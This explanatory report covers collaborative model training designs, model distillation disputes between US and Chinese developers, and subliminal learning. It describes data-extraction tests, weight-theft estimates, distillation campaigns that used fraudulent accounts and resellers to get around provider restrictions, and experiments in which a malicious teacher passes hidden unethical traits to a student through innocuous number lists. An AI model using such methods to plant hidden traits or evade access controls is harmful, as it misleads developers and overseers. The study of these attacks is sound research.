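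For the full test, Shi and colleagues trained seven private experts on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The owners were simulated, as one team held all the data and trained every expert. The combined model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion of them for each token.

| Test | Public model | Best single expert | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
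| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Average of all 11 groups of tests | 42.4 | 41.8 | 52.4 |

The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 41%, but the average score rises from 42.4 to 52.4, which is only 24%. More than half of that rise comes from mathematics and code, where the public model could do almost nothing. Without those two groups, the average still improves solidly, from 50.8 to 56.7.

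Keeping the data apart reduces performance somewhat. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a conventional mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but needed about twice as much computing. With the same computing as FlexOlmo, the conventional model trained on only half the data and scored 46.3.

When an owner withdraws, the operator deletes its expert and removes its r from the router. Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, said in its August newsletter that owners could leave "without any major damage" (Ai2, 2025). When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, news writing got worse and unrelated tasks barely changed. But this was an easy case, because the public model already wrote news fairly well. Removing the maths expert would probably do far more damage, since the public model scored only 8.2 in mathematics. An owner whose expert has a rare skill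 could therefore have considerable bargaining power once customers depend on it.

Deletion also works only if the operator carries it out. Anyone who kept a copy of the expert could go on using it, so an owner would need a contract as well as the technical option to leave.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether someone with the model could recover the private data. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the maths collection and generated ten continuations per document. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen the collection, 1.6% for the maths expert alone and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the maths expert included. The team chose mathematics because it was the smallest collection and its expert had seen it three times, so the other experts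 probably leak less.

The 1.6% figure is the better guide for an owner, because the operator holds the expert and can run it on its own. That rate would be harmless for web pages about algebra but unacceptable for medical records. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, despite the loss of accuracy that deterred MELLODDY's companies.

### Chat training, smaller experts and experts that stay at home

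FlexOlmo's experts mainly add knowledge. Commercial chatbots also need post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse harmful requests. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that freezing the shared layers works badly at this stage, probably because post-training has to change how attention works. They unfroze the shared layers step by step and then averaged the different versions. With experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, the combined model scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything. However, the combined model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7.

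This version is also less suitable for owners who distrust one another. Its router trained on a sample of data from every subject, which private owners might refuse to provide. Because the shared layers are an average of all the owners' versions, deleting an expert would no longer fully remove the influence of its data.

Full-size experts also take up a lot of memory. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) stored only a compressed version of the difference between each private expert and the public one. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters has about 16.8 million entries, but two thin tables, 4,096 by 64 and 64 by 4,096, can approximate it with about 524,000 entries in total. Compression cut a seven-expert FlexOlmo from 33.3 billion parameters to 10.8 billion, and its average score rose from 45.5 to 47.2. Experts needed thicker tables to do well on reasoning tests than on knowledge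 tests.

Owners who don't want to hand over their experts can keep them on their own computers. *PC-MoE* (Zhang, Ding and Low, 2025) describes a design in which each party has its own attention layers and a share of the experts. When a router chooses another party's expert, only the token's current list of numbers is sent to that party, and gradients return the same way. With eight parties, average accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 40.9% for pooled data and 38.6% for parties training alone. An attack on the exchanged gradients recovered a few single words and no two-word sequences, but this test predates *TIGER*, the stronger attack described earlier, so it may understate the risk. Every party must also keep its computers running for as long as anyone uses the model.

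### Unextractable Protocol Models: transforms that cancel

In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) consider participants who contribute computing power rather than private data. The code and training data can be public. The participants want to sell access to the finished model and divide the revenue, which won't work if one of them can take a copy and sell access for less.

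They therefore cut the model into stages, which are consecutive blocks of layers, and each participant runs one stage and passes the result on. A thief could still collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new name to receive a different one. To prevent this, the protocol keeps changing the stages in ways that cancel out.

Suppose a model has two stages, and each multiplies its input by a matrix, a small table of numbers. To multiply (p, q) by a matrix, take p times its first row plus q times its second row. Let the two matrices be

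A = rows (1, 1) and (0, 1)
B = rows (2, 0) and (1, 1)

For the input (1, 2), the first stage gives 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 3). The second turns this into 1 × (2, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3).

Now the first participant picks a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹, and sends both to the second. The first replaces A with AT, the second replaces B with T⁻¹B, and both discard T. The output stays the same, because T and T⁻¹ cancel:

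(AT)(T⁻¹B) = AB

After a while they do this again with a new matrix. The table uses T₁ = rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), followed by T₂ = rows (0, 1) and (1, 0):

| Pieces used | First matrix | Second matrix | Passed between stages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (5, 3) |
| Both after T₁ | (−1, 1), (−1, 0) | (−1, −1), (2, 0) | (−3, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Both after T₂ | (1, −1), (0, −1) | (2, 0), (−1, −1) | (1, −3) | (5, 3) |
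| First saved after T₁, second after T₂ | (−1, 1), (−1, 0) | (2, 0), (−1, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−7, −1) |

In the last row, the second matrix needs a message that includes T₂, but the older first matrix produces one without it. A thief who knew T₂ could repair the mismatch. Participants see the most recent transform, so they could match pieces saved one step apart. The protocol therefore makes newcomers wait two steps. To match pieces saved further apart, the thief needs the product of all the transforms in between. For a model whose layers are 2,048 numbers wide, that product is a matrix of about 4.2 million unknown numbers at each boundary.

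Transformers give extra protection because each layer also carries its input forward and adds it to its output. This ties the parameters inside a stage to the transforms at both of its ends, so a thief has to collect every stage within three consecutive steps. Long and colleagues estimate the chance as

chance ≈ (N − 2) × (3pR)ˢ

where N is the number of steps, p the thief's share of all the computers, R the number of copies of each stage and S the number of stages. With 20 stages, ten copies of each and a thief who controls 0.1% of the computers, the chance over 1,000 steps is about 3 in 10²⁸. Without the transforms it would be about 99.9%.

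The protection weakens quickly as the thief's share grows. By the more exact version of the formula, a thief with 3% of the computers has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of succeeding in any three steps. At one step every 30 seconds, the thief would succeed in about ten days on average. This assumes the protocol reassigns computers at random at every step. Long and colleagues would keep the computers in place, which makes theft harder, but their design still depends on most participants being honest.

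### Overhead, attacks and the cost of rebuilding the model

Applying a transform every 30 seconds made a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 take about 3% longer to run and use 10% more memory and 0.1% more data traffic. Rounding errors build up as transforms accumulate, but after 10,000 of them the predictions were practically unchanged as long as the team kept a high-precision copy of each stage. The transforms added 1.6% to training time, and three sizes of GPT-2 learned as well with them as without. The team had to use the Muon optimiser because the more common Adam stores squared gradients, which lose the plus and minus signs needed to apply a transform.

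A thief might work out the missing transform from the messages between stages. In the example, the same input produced (−3, 1) at one time and (1, −3) at another, and two such pairs would usually be enough to calculate T₂. In a real network the same input is unlikely to pass through twice, but a thief who also controlled an earlier stage could send the same false message both times. Long and colleagues argue that other participants would notice, because the false messages would differ from those in the other copies of that stage. They did not measure how often this check would work.

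The Unextractable Protocol Models paper did test an attack in which a thief collects mismatched pieces and repairs them by further training. Right after assembly, the model was about as bad as one with random parameters. Restoring it to roughly the quality of Meta's original took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch to that level, and reaching a higher quality took about 80%.

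The 60% may be too high for a real system, because the experiment put a mismatch between every pair of neighbouring layers. A real participant would probably hold several layers that still fit one another, leaving less to repair. Long and colleagues think an individual thief couldn't afford even 10% of the cost of a very large model. A rival laboratory could, but it could also afford to train its own model.

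All the experiments ran on one machine, so they didn't cover attacks that use timing or other physical clues. The paper also acknowledges that nobody could inspect the complete parameters for safety problems, or easily shut down a harmful model. This would be a serious drawback for a powerful model, though it may be acceptable for a small research one.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment protects a model by running programs in an isolated part of a chip, where they and their data are hidden from the machine's owner. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it can also certify that a particular program produced a particular output. Two companies could load their private data into such hardware, check that it was running the training program they had agreed on, and keep the finished parameters inside. They wouldn't need transforms or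 many independent participants.

Instead they would have to trust the chip maker. A design flaw or a stolen signing key could expose everything at once, and Seo and colleagues warn that trusted hardware is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. For two large companies, trusted hardware is probably still a better choice than Unextractable Protocol Models, since they already rely on chip makers and can sue them. The costs are harder to compare. Allen and colleagues say that advocates of decentralised training have focused on showing that it is possible and need to compare its cost with that of centralised systems more rigorously.

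### Pools of models from many contributors

Feng and colleagues tested whether a system improves as more people contribute models. They asked 236 researchers for models and received the 61 mentioned earlier. They kept the 32 that did best on a separate set of questions, then combined 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of them using 14 methods. The 15 test tasks covered general questions, reasoning, factual knowledge, safety and following instructions.

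Scores rose by an average of 29% as the number of combined models grew from 2 to 32. The best combinations beat the strongest conventional models in the study by up to 15%. Those conventional models included Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the 32 models put together. But they date from around 2024, so the study doesn't show that a pool of small models can compete with the leading systems of 2026.

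A larger pool also uses more computing, so the team then fixed its size at eight and varied only the mixture:

| Change in the pool of eight models | Average gain |
|---|---|
| From US models only to mostly models from other countries | 18.8% |
| From one university to eight institutions | 18.0% |
| From eight copies of one model to eight different models | 14.5% |
| From similar answers to varied answers, in random pools | 3.8% |

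Diversity helped in every case. The larger gains may partly come from better models, because a pool restricted to one university has fewer good models to choose from. The random pools partly avoid this problem, and their gain was much smaller.

Some methods did not benefit from adding more models. When a router had to pick one model for each question, larger pools made the choice harder and sometimes lowered the score. Routers were also easy to exploit. When two of eight models were malicious, accuracy fell by up to 73%. The three best methods all trained the contributed models further. One of them, model swarms, needs direct access to the models' parameters. In the other two, the models answer questions, judge or criticise one another's answers, and then train on the results. In principle, each owner could do that training itself and keep its parameters private.

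### Federated inference: sharing answers but not training

Seo and colleagues' strict version of federated inference hides the question and the models as well as the individual answers. It splits each number into random parts, so 7 might become 112 on one computer and −105 on another. The computers can add split numbers without exchanging anything, but multiplying and comparing them takes many messages.

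This makes the method very slow. Even on a single computer, with no network delays, the protected calculations took roughly 50 to 200 times as long as ordinary ones. For three copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, one answer took 19 seconds with the computers in one data centre and 18 minutes with them on three continents. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and repeat the calculation for every token, so strict federated inference is not practical for them at present.

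Combining models' predictions doesn't always help, either. Seo and colleagues trained five classifiers on different parts of a set of everyday pictures. When the parts differed moderately, averaging the five predictions gave 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for the best single model. When each classifier had seen very different categories, averaging gave 29%, compared with 41% for the best single model. A firm would therefore want to know how its partners' training data differ from its own, but the partners are trying to hide that information.

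### What leading laboratories would have to share first

| Design | What participants must have in common | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo | A base model, with its architecture, tokenizer and attention layers | Each owner's expert, to the operator |
| Unextractable Protocol Models | Architecture, tokenizer and training code | One stage at a time, to the participant running it |
| Trusted hardware | A training program and a chip maker that everyone accepts | Only the agreed output, if the hardware is secure |
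| Pools that exchange text | A format for questions and answers | Each model's answers |
| Strict federated inference | The same list of possible outputs, which for language models means the same tokenizer | Only the combined answer |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each keep their base model secret. To use FlexOlmo together, one of them would have to give its model to the others, or all three would have to adopt an open one. An expert trained on an open model would learn from the company's data but would not gain the abilities of the company's own best model. FlexOlmo therefore suits organisations with valuable data but no leading model. Ai2 named health care, government and academia as likely users when it invited its first partners.

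Unextractable Protocol Models suit the laboratories even less well. If three laboratories supplied equal amounts of computing, each would control a third of the network, far more than the security calculation allows. They could agree by contract always to run the same stages, so that none holds the others' parts. But then any one could stop the model by withdrawing, and the gradients crossing each boundary could reveal how the neighbouring stage works, as they did with the two halves of the mobile network model.

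### How to price a contribution

FlexOlmo makes fair payment easier to calculate than it was in MELLODDY. An operator could find the Shapley values of seven private experts by testing all 128 combinations, switching experts on and off instead of training a new model for each combination. The result would still depend on the choice of test. The maths expert's owner would earn a lot if payment were based on the tests in the table above, but very little if it were based on what the expert adds for customers who want news summaries. Paying owners according to how often the router chooses their experts would be simpler, but each owner trains its own part of the router and could adjust it so that its expert receives more tokens.

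Ranking models by their own test scores wouldn't work well either. Feng and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well a model did alone and how much it added to a group, with correlations below 0.18. In strict federated inference, nobody can see each model's answers or check them against the right ones. Seo and colleagues found that rewarding confidence or agreement was not reliably fairer than an equal split when the firms' data differed greatly, so they divided the fee equally. Under that rule, a firm could submit a poor model and still collect a full share.

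Contributors to Unextractable Protocol Models could be paid for their computing time, if someone checks the work. Pools that exchange text are the easiest to price, because each laboratory can charge for every token its model produces, as it already does. But the buyer can keep the answers and train another model on them.

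## Distillation with and without permission: Apple, Google and the dispute with Chinese developers

A company distills a rival's model when it trains its own model on the answers the rival's model gives. Apple reportedly has Google's permission to distill Gemini, Google's main family of models. US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

### How a student learns from probabilities

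A language model scores every token it might write next and converts the scores into probabilities. In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, traces the method to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and only three words can follow. The usual measure of error is

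loss = p₁ × ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ × ln(p₂/q₂) + p₃ × ln(p₃/q₃)

where each p is one of the teacher's probabilities, each q is one of the student's, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Next word | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p × ln(p/q) | Slope for the word's score (q − p) | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.243 | −0.2 | 0.49 |
| sofa | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.122 | −0.1 | 0.22 |
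| moon | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.139 | +0.3 | 0.29 |

The loss is 0.226, and it would be zero only if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training raises the scores of "mat" and "sofa", which have negative slopes, and lowers the score of "moon". If each score moves by the full amount of its slope, the loss falls to 0.112.

A confident teacher might give "mat" a probability of 0.99, which leaves little to learn about the other two words. Developers can even out the probabilities by dividing every score by the same number before converting the scores to probabilities. Dividing the scores by 2 would change the teacher's probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

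### What the teacher's owner has to provide

Providers show outside customers the words that a model writes but not the full list of probabilities, so Lambert concludes that distillation in this strict sense is impossible through ordinary commercial access. If the teacher writes "mat", the student's developer has to treat "mat" as the only right answer, and the slopes become −0.6, +0.2 and +0.4. Training then lowers the score of "sofa", although the teacher gave it a probability of 30%.

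The error shrinks with more answers. Over many attempts, the teacher writes "mat" six times in ten, "sofa" three times and "moon" once, and the slopes average to the same −0.2, −0.1 and +0.3 as before. A developer can therefore learn the same thing from the teacher's answers as from its probabilities, but needs many more answers.

For hard problems, the final answer alone doesn't teach a student model much. A student that sees only "17 × 24 = 408" might memorise the number. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68 and the two add up to 408, the student can learn a method that works for other numbers. Written reasoning is so useful for training that many providers now hide it. Lambert thinks this is probably why Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning.

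A developer with access to the teacher's internal computations can also train the student to imitate the numbers the teacher's layers produce. The layers can differ in width. If the student's layer produces 2,048 numbers and the teacher's produces 4,096, the developer trains a matrix to convert one set to the size of the other, then adds the squared difference between them to the loss. The developer still has to decide which student layer to match with which teacher layer, and this gets harder as the designs diverge.

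| The student learns from | What the teacher's owner must provide | What the two models must have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | The probability of every possible token | The same tokenizer, or a way to convert between two |
| Answers | Ordinary paid access | Nothing |
| Written reasoning | The reasoning text | Nothing |
| Internal computations | The parameters, or a server that returns the layers' outputs | Layers that correspond roughly |

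In all of these methods, the student trains on examples the teacher has already produced. In another version, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each word the student chose. The student learns to correct its own mistakes, but the developer has to run the teacher throughout training. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds both versions in the training of this year's leading models. A developer without access to the probabilities can approximate on-policy distillation by asking the teacher to grade the student's work.

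### The agreement between Apple and Google

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement (Google, 2026). It said the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, which power Apple's AI features, would be based on Gemini and Google's cloud technology, but it didn't mention distillation. Apple promised a more personalised Siri within the year and said its AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and its Private Cloud Compute servers.

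The Information reported in March that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centers and can use it to make smaller models, including some that run on Apple's devices. It had already reported that Apple could fine-tune a version of Gemini. The March report relied on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. According to The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation*, a summary of the same report, Gemini produces answers and written reasoning for the smaller models to train on, and Apple is still developing its own models. The reports do not specify which of Apple's features, if any, run on a distilled model.

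The Decoder also writes that full access lets Apple build small models that reach Gemini's answers in the same way as Gemini, which overstates the similarity. A student model can learn to write similar reasoning, but with far fewer parameters it can't perform all the same calculations, and it will probably do worse on questions unlike its training examples.

Apple probably wants this access to build small models for specific tasks, since a phone has limited memory and battery. Google designed Gemini for chatbots and business customers, but distillation lets Apple choose the questions Gemini answers and keep the abilities it needs.

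The companies didn't disclose the price. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites the outlet's earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple*, put the number of iPhone users at about 1.5 billion, so the fee would be about 67 cents per user a year. They add that the deal isn't exclusive and Apple has a history of learning from suppliers and then bringing the technology in-house.

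Google would therefore want limits on how Apple can use its students. The public doesn't know whether Apple may keep using them after the agreement ends, sell access to them, or use them as teachers for the next generation of its own models. These questions matter more than the right to run Gemini, because Google can't easily take back what a student has learned, even though it can withdraw Gemini.

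It is also unclear who is responsible for a student model's mistakes. They may come from Gemini's answers, Apple's choice of questions or the smaller model's reduced ability. A student can also pick up hidden traits from teacher output that looks harmless. Apple can investigate more easily than Nokia or Qualcomm because it can put the same question to both models. If Gemini makes the same mistake, Apple's model probably inherited it; if Gemini answers correctly, the mistake more likely arose in Apple's training. The contract presumably specifies who pays in each case, but neither company has published it.

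### The accusations against Chinese developers

Most customers have no such agreement. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). Lambert recalls that American academics and developers of open models worried about these rules in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded because no provider took action against the smaller developers.

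OpenAI and Anthropic were less tolerant of larger developers in 2026. In a February letter described by Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' output. On February 23, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they had also broken its regional restrictions, since it doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China.

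| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | About 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, images | About 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and use of tools | About 130 to 325 billion |

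The token counts use Lambert's guess at the length of an exchange, so they are rough.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That switch alone is weak evidence, since ordinary customers also move quickly to a better model. The links to named staff would be strong evidence if Anthropic published them, but only Anthropic and its partners have the logs.

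The US government then took up the subject in a White House memo of April 23, which described tens of thousands of proxy accounts (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation attack it knew of. In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

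The most detailed official account is *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on September 8. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say the companies used resellers that hide the customer's identity and bought subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. They also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data.

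Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek published R1. Later updates of V3 might explain why these models are listed, but not the dates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These slips are a reason not to treat the advisory's lists as precise evidence, though they don't show that the main accusation is false.

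### Replies from Moonshot and Beijing

In mid-July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kratsios said had drawn on Fable 5. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable 5 had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so the company must have set a world record by distilling, training and releasing a leading model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

Xia's count is probably too short. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that Fable 5 was available before the US government had it switched off for a time. Even so, Masnick's contacts could not see how Moonshot would have had time to use it. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports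 that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence. The agencies repeated the claim in September without saying how much Fable 5 data Moonshot had collected or when. Moonshot may have used a little Fable 5 data in the last stage of training, but it could hardly have built K3 around that data.

China's Ministry of Commerce has made two arguments that are in tension. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) rejects the accusations as lacking evidence and any legal basis, but also argues that everyone distils, including American companies that train on Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry repeated both arguments and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

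The comparison with American companies is only partly fair. Chinese developers publish many of their models for download, usually under licences that allow this kind of use, while the American providers in the dispute forbid it. Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters, but they made no firm commitments.

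### How much distillation helped Chinese models

The US government believes that large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, the same official said. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Chinese developers undoubtedly use distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. In one openly published project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on whoever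 makes the next breakthrough.

The amount of data gives a rough idea of the effect. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert helped to build, used about 20 billion tokens of examples in the stage of training where distilled data matters most. The 150 to 400 billion tokens that Moonshot and MiniMax may have taken from Claude would be enough to improve a model noticeably. DeepSeek's share would be less than a fifth of the amount used for Olmo 3, and Lambert expects its effect to be negligible. These figures exclude anything the companies may have collected from OpenAI, Google or accounts that Anthropic missed.

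However, more data from a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Developers of open models have had trouble replacing older teachers with the strongest current ones, and often find that a smaller model teaches better. Developers also tend to use distilled examples at the start of post-training, then move to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model has to make its own attempts, so the developer must pay for the computing. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American company Zyphra, also attributes the larger gains to this later stage. Zyphra still distils other companies' models, mainly because it costs much less than hiring experts to write examples.

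Chinese developers have an unusually strong reason to save on computing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. When a company buys an answer from Claude, Anthropic's chips compute it. Distillation therefore weakens American restrictions on chip exports, though Anthropic points out that collecting and using answers on this scale also requires advanced chips.

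Distillation probably helped most where American models had a clear lead, such as in coding agents, and saved months of work there. But it can't be the whole explanation, because companies worldwide can buy access to the same teacher models and very few have produced anything close to the leading models. Kratsios himself has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as providers get better at blocking access. If he is right, the gap should widen again, which would be better evidence than either side has offered so far.

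### How providers detect it, and what they tell one another

A single distillation request looks like any other. Even the average fraudulent account in Anthropic's figures made only about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could match. Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and thousands of variations on one question about the same narrow skill. Another warning sign is repeated attempts to make the model write out its reasoning. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

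Resellers make this harder by mixing the requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one Anthropic closed.

Once a provider suspects distillation, it can close the account or make its answers less useful for training. The agencies recommend subtle changes to the answers, while Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that won't affect legitimate customers. That will be difficult, because a provider that misidentifies a customer would be selling them deliberately worse answers without saying so. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such changes.

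No provider sees all of a campaign that spreads across several of them, so sharing information is useful. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, and it used other companies' observations to confirm some of its attributions. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, describes coordination among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Frontier Model Forum, a safety organisation that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would be the natural place for this coordination, but Anthropic doesn't specify in its announcement which channel it uses.

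This cooperation is limited. The companies can exchange internet addresses and descriptions of suspicious behaviour without revealing anything about their models, although they need to handle customer data carefully, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the White House promised in the April memo to share its own information and help companies coordinate. Lawfare found these measures underwhelming.

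### Whether distillation takes something from the teacher's owner

Anthropic argues that distillation lets competitors acquire an ability for a fraction of the time and money needed to develop it. Fewer companies may want to pay for experiments, including the ones that fail, if another company can buy the successful result for the price of a subscription. The fee for each answer covers the cost of running the model but may not cover much of the research.

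Masnick says calling this theft is nonsense. In his view, a student model learns from another model's outputs, just as the leading models learned from other people's text. Fortune (2026) likewise discusses Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay authors over pirated books. A rule that let a lab learn from everyone else's work but forbade others to learn from its own would mainly protect companies that are already ahead.

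The two cases differ in that the developers Anthropic accuses allegedly opened accounts under false names and agreed to terms they meant to break, while most authors never had an agreement with an AI company. But many websites also forbid automated copying in their terms, so laboratories that want their own terms strictly enforced should expect questions about whether they followed those of other websites.

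American developers are affected too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that they cannot lawfully distil the best American models directly, but may lawfully build on Chinese open models that could contain some of the same abilities. Sequoia invests in AI companies and would benefit from cheaper access, but the problem it describes is real. A paid licence like Apple's would solve it if providers were willing to sell one to smaller competitors.

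Anthropic also objects on safety grounds, because a student trained on millions of answers about programming learns few of the teacher's refusals and so may offer dangerous abilities without the safeguards. This is plausible, but it is a reason to give any student safety training and testing, whether or not its developer had permission. Apple would need to test its students for the same problem.

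### What contract, copyright and trade-secret law can reach

Distillation is not illegal in itself, so its legality depends largely on how a developer obtained the answers. Contract law fits the American accusations best, since Anthropic's complaint is that the companies broke its terms of service. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a developer buys access through a reseller, the reseller may be the only one who accepted the terms, and a developer who downloads answers that someone else published has not accepted any terms. The provider would also have to prove its losses and enforce a judgment in China, which is slower than closing accounts.

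Copyright is a weaker tool because it protects particular text or code, not the skills that distillation mostly passes on. US law also requires a human author, so an answer that a model wrote on its own probably has no copyright. Where rights do exist, AI providers' terms usually give them to the customer.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers that a company sells to millions of customers are hard to describe as secret, and US law generally allows people to study a product they obtained lawfully to find out how it works. But providers deliberately withhold hidden reasoning. A developer that used false accounts and tricks to extract it could face a serious claim, stronger than any against a developer that had only collected ordinary answers.

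Governments can act more quickly. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign companies over what he called theft. Sanctions wouldn't require Anthropic or OpenAI to win a case first, which makes the mistakes in the September advisory more troubling.

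## Subliminal learning: traits that pass between models through unrelated data

A student model can acquire a teacher model's traits from data that never mention them. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, named it subliminal learning, and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. In their best-known experiment, a teacher with a preference for owls generated only lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists developed the same preference. A company that receives a dataset from a competitor could therefore read every example and still not know what its model will learn.

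### The experiment with numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a language model to love a certain animal. This is the teacher.
2. They ask it to continue thousands of lists such as "845, 778, 982".
3. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
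5. They ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways and compare its answers with those of the untrained model.

In one of their tests, the untrained model named the wolf 8.9% of the time and the student 50.4%.

The original study also used computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems, according to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. Students of malicious teachers gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Cloud told Scientific American, in *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones came with a trait. In the same article, the policy researcher Merve Hickok suspected that the filters had missed some meaningful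 references.

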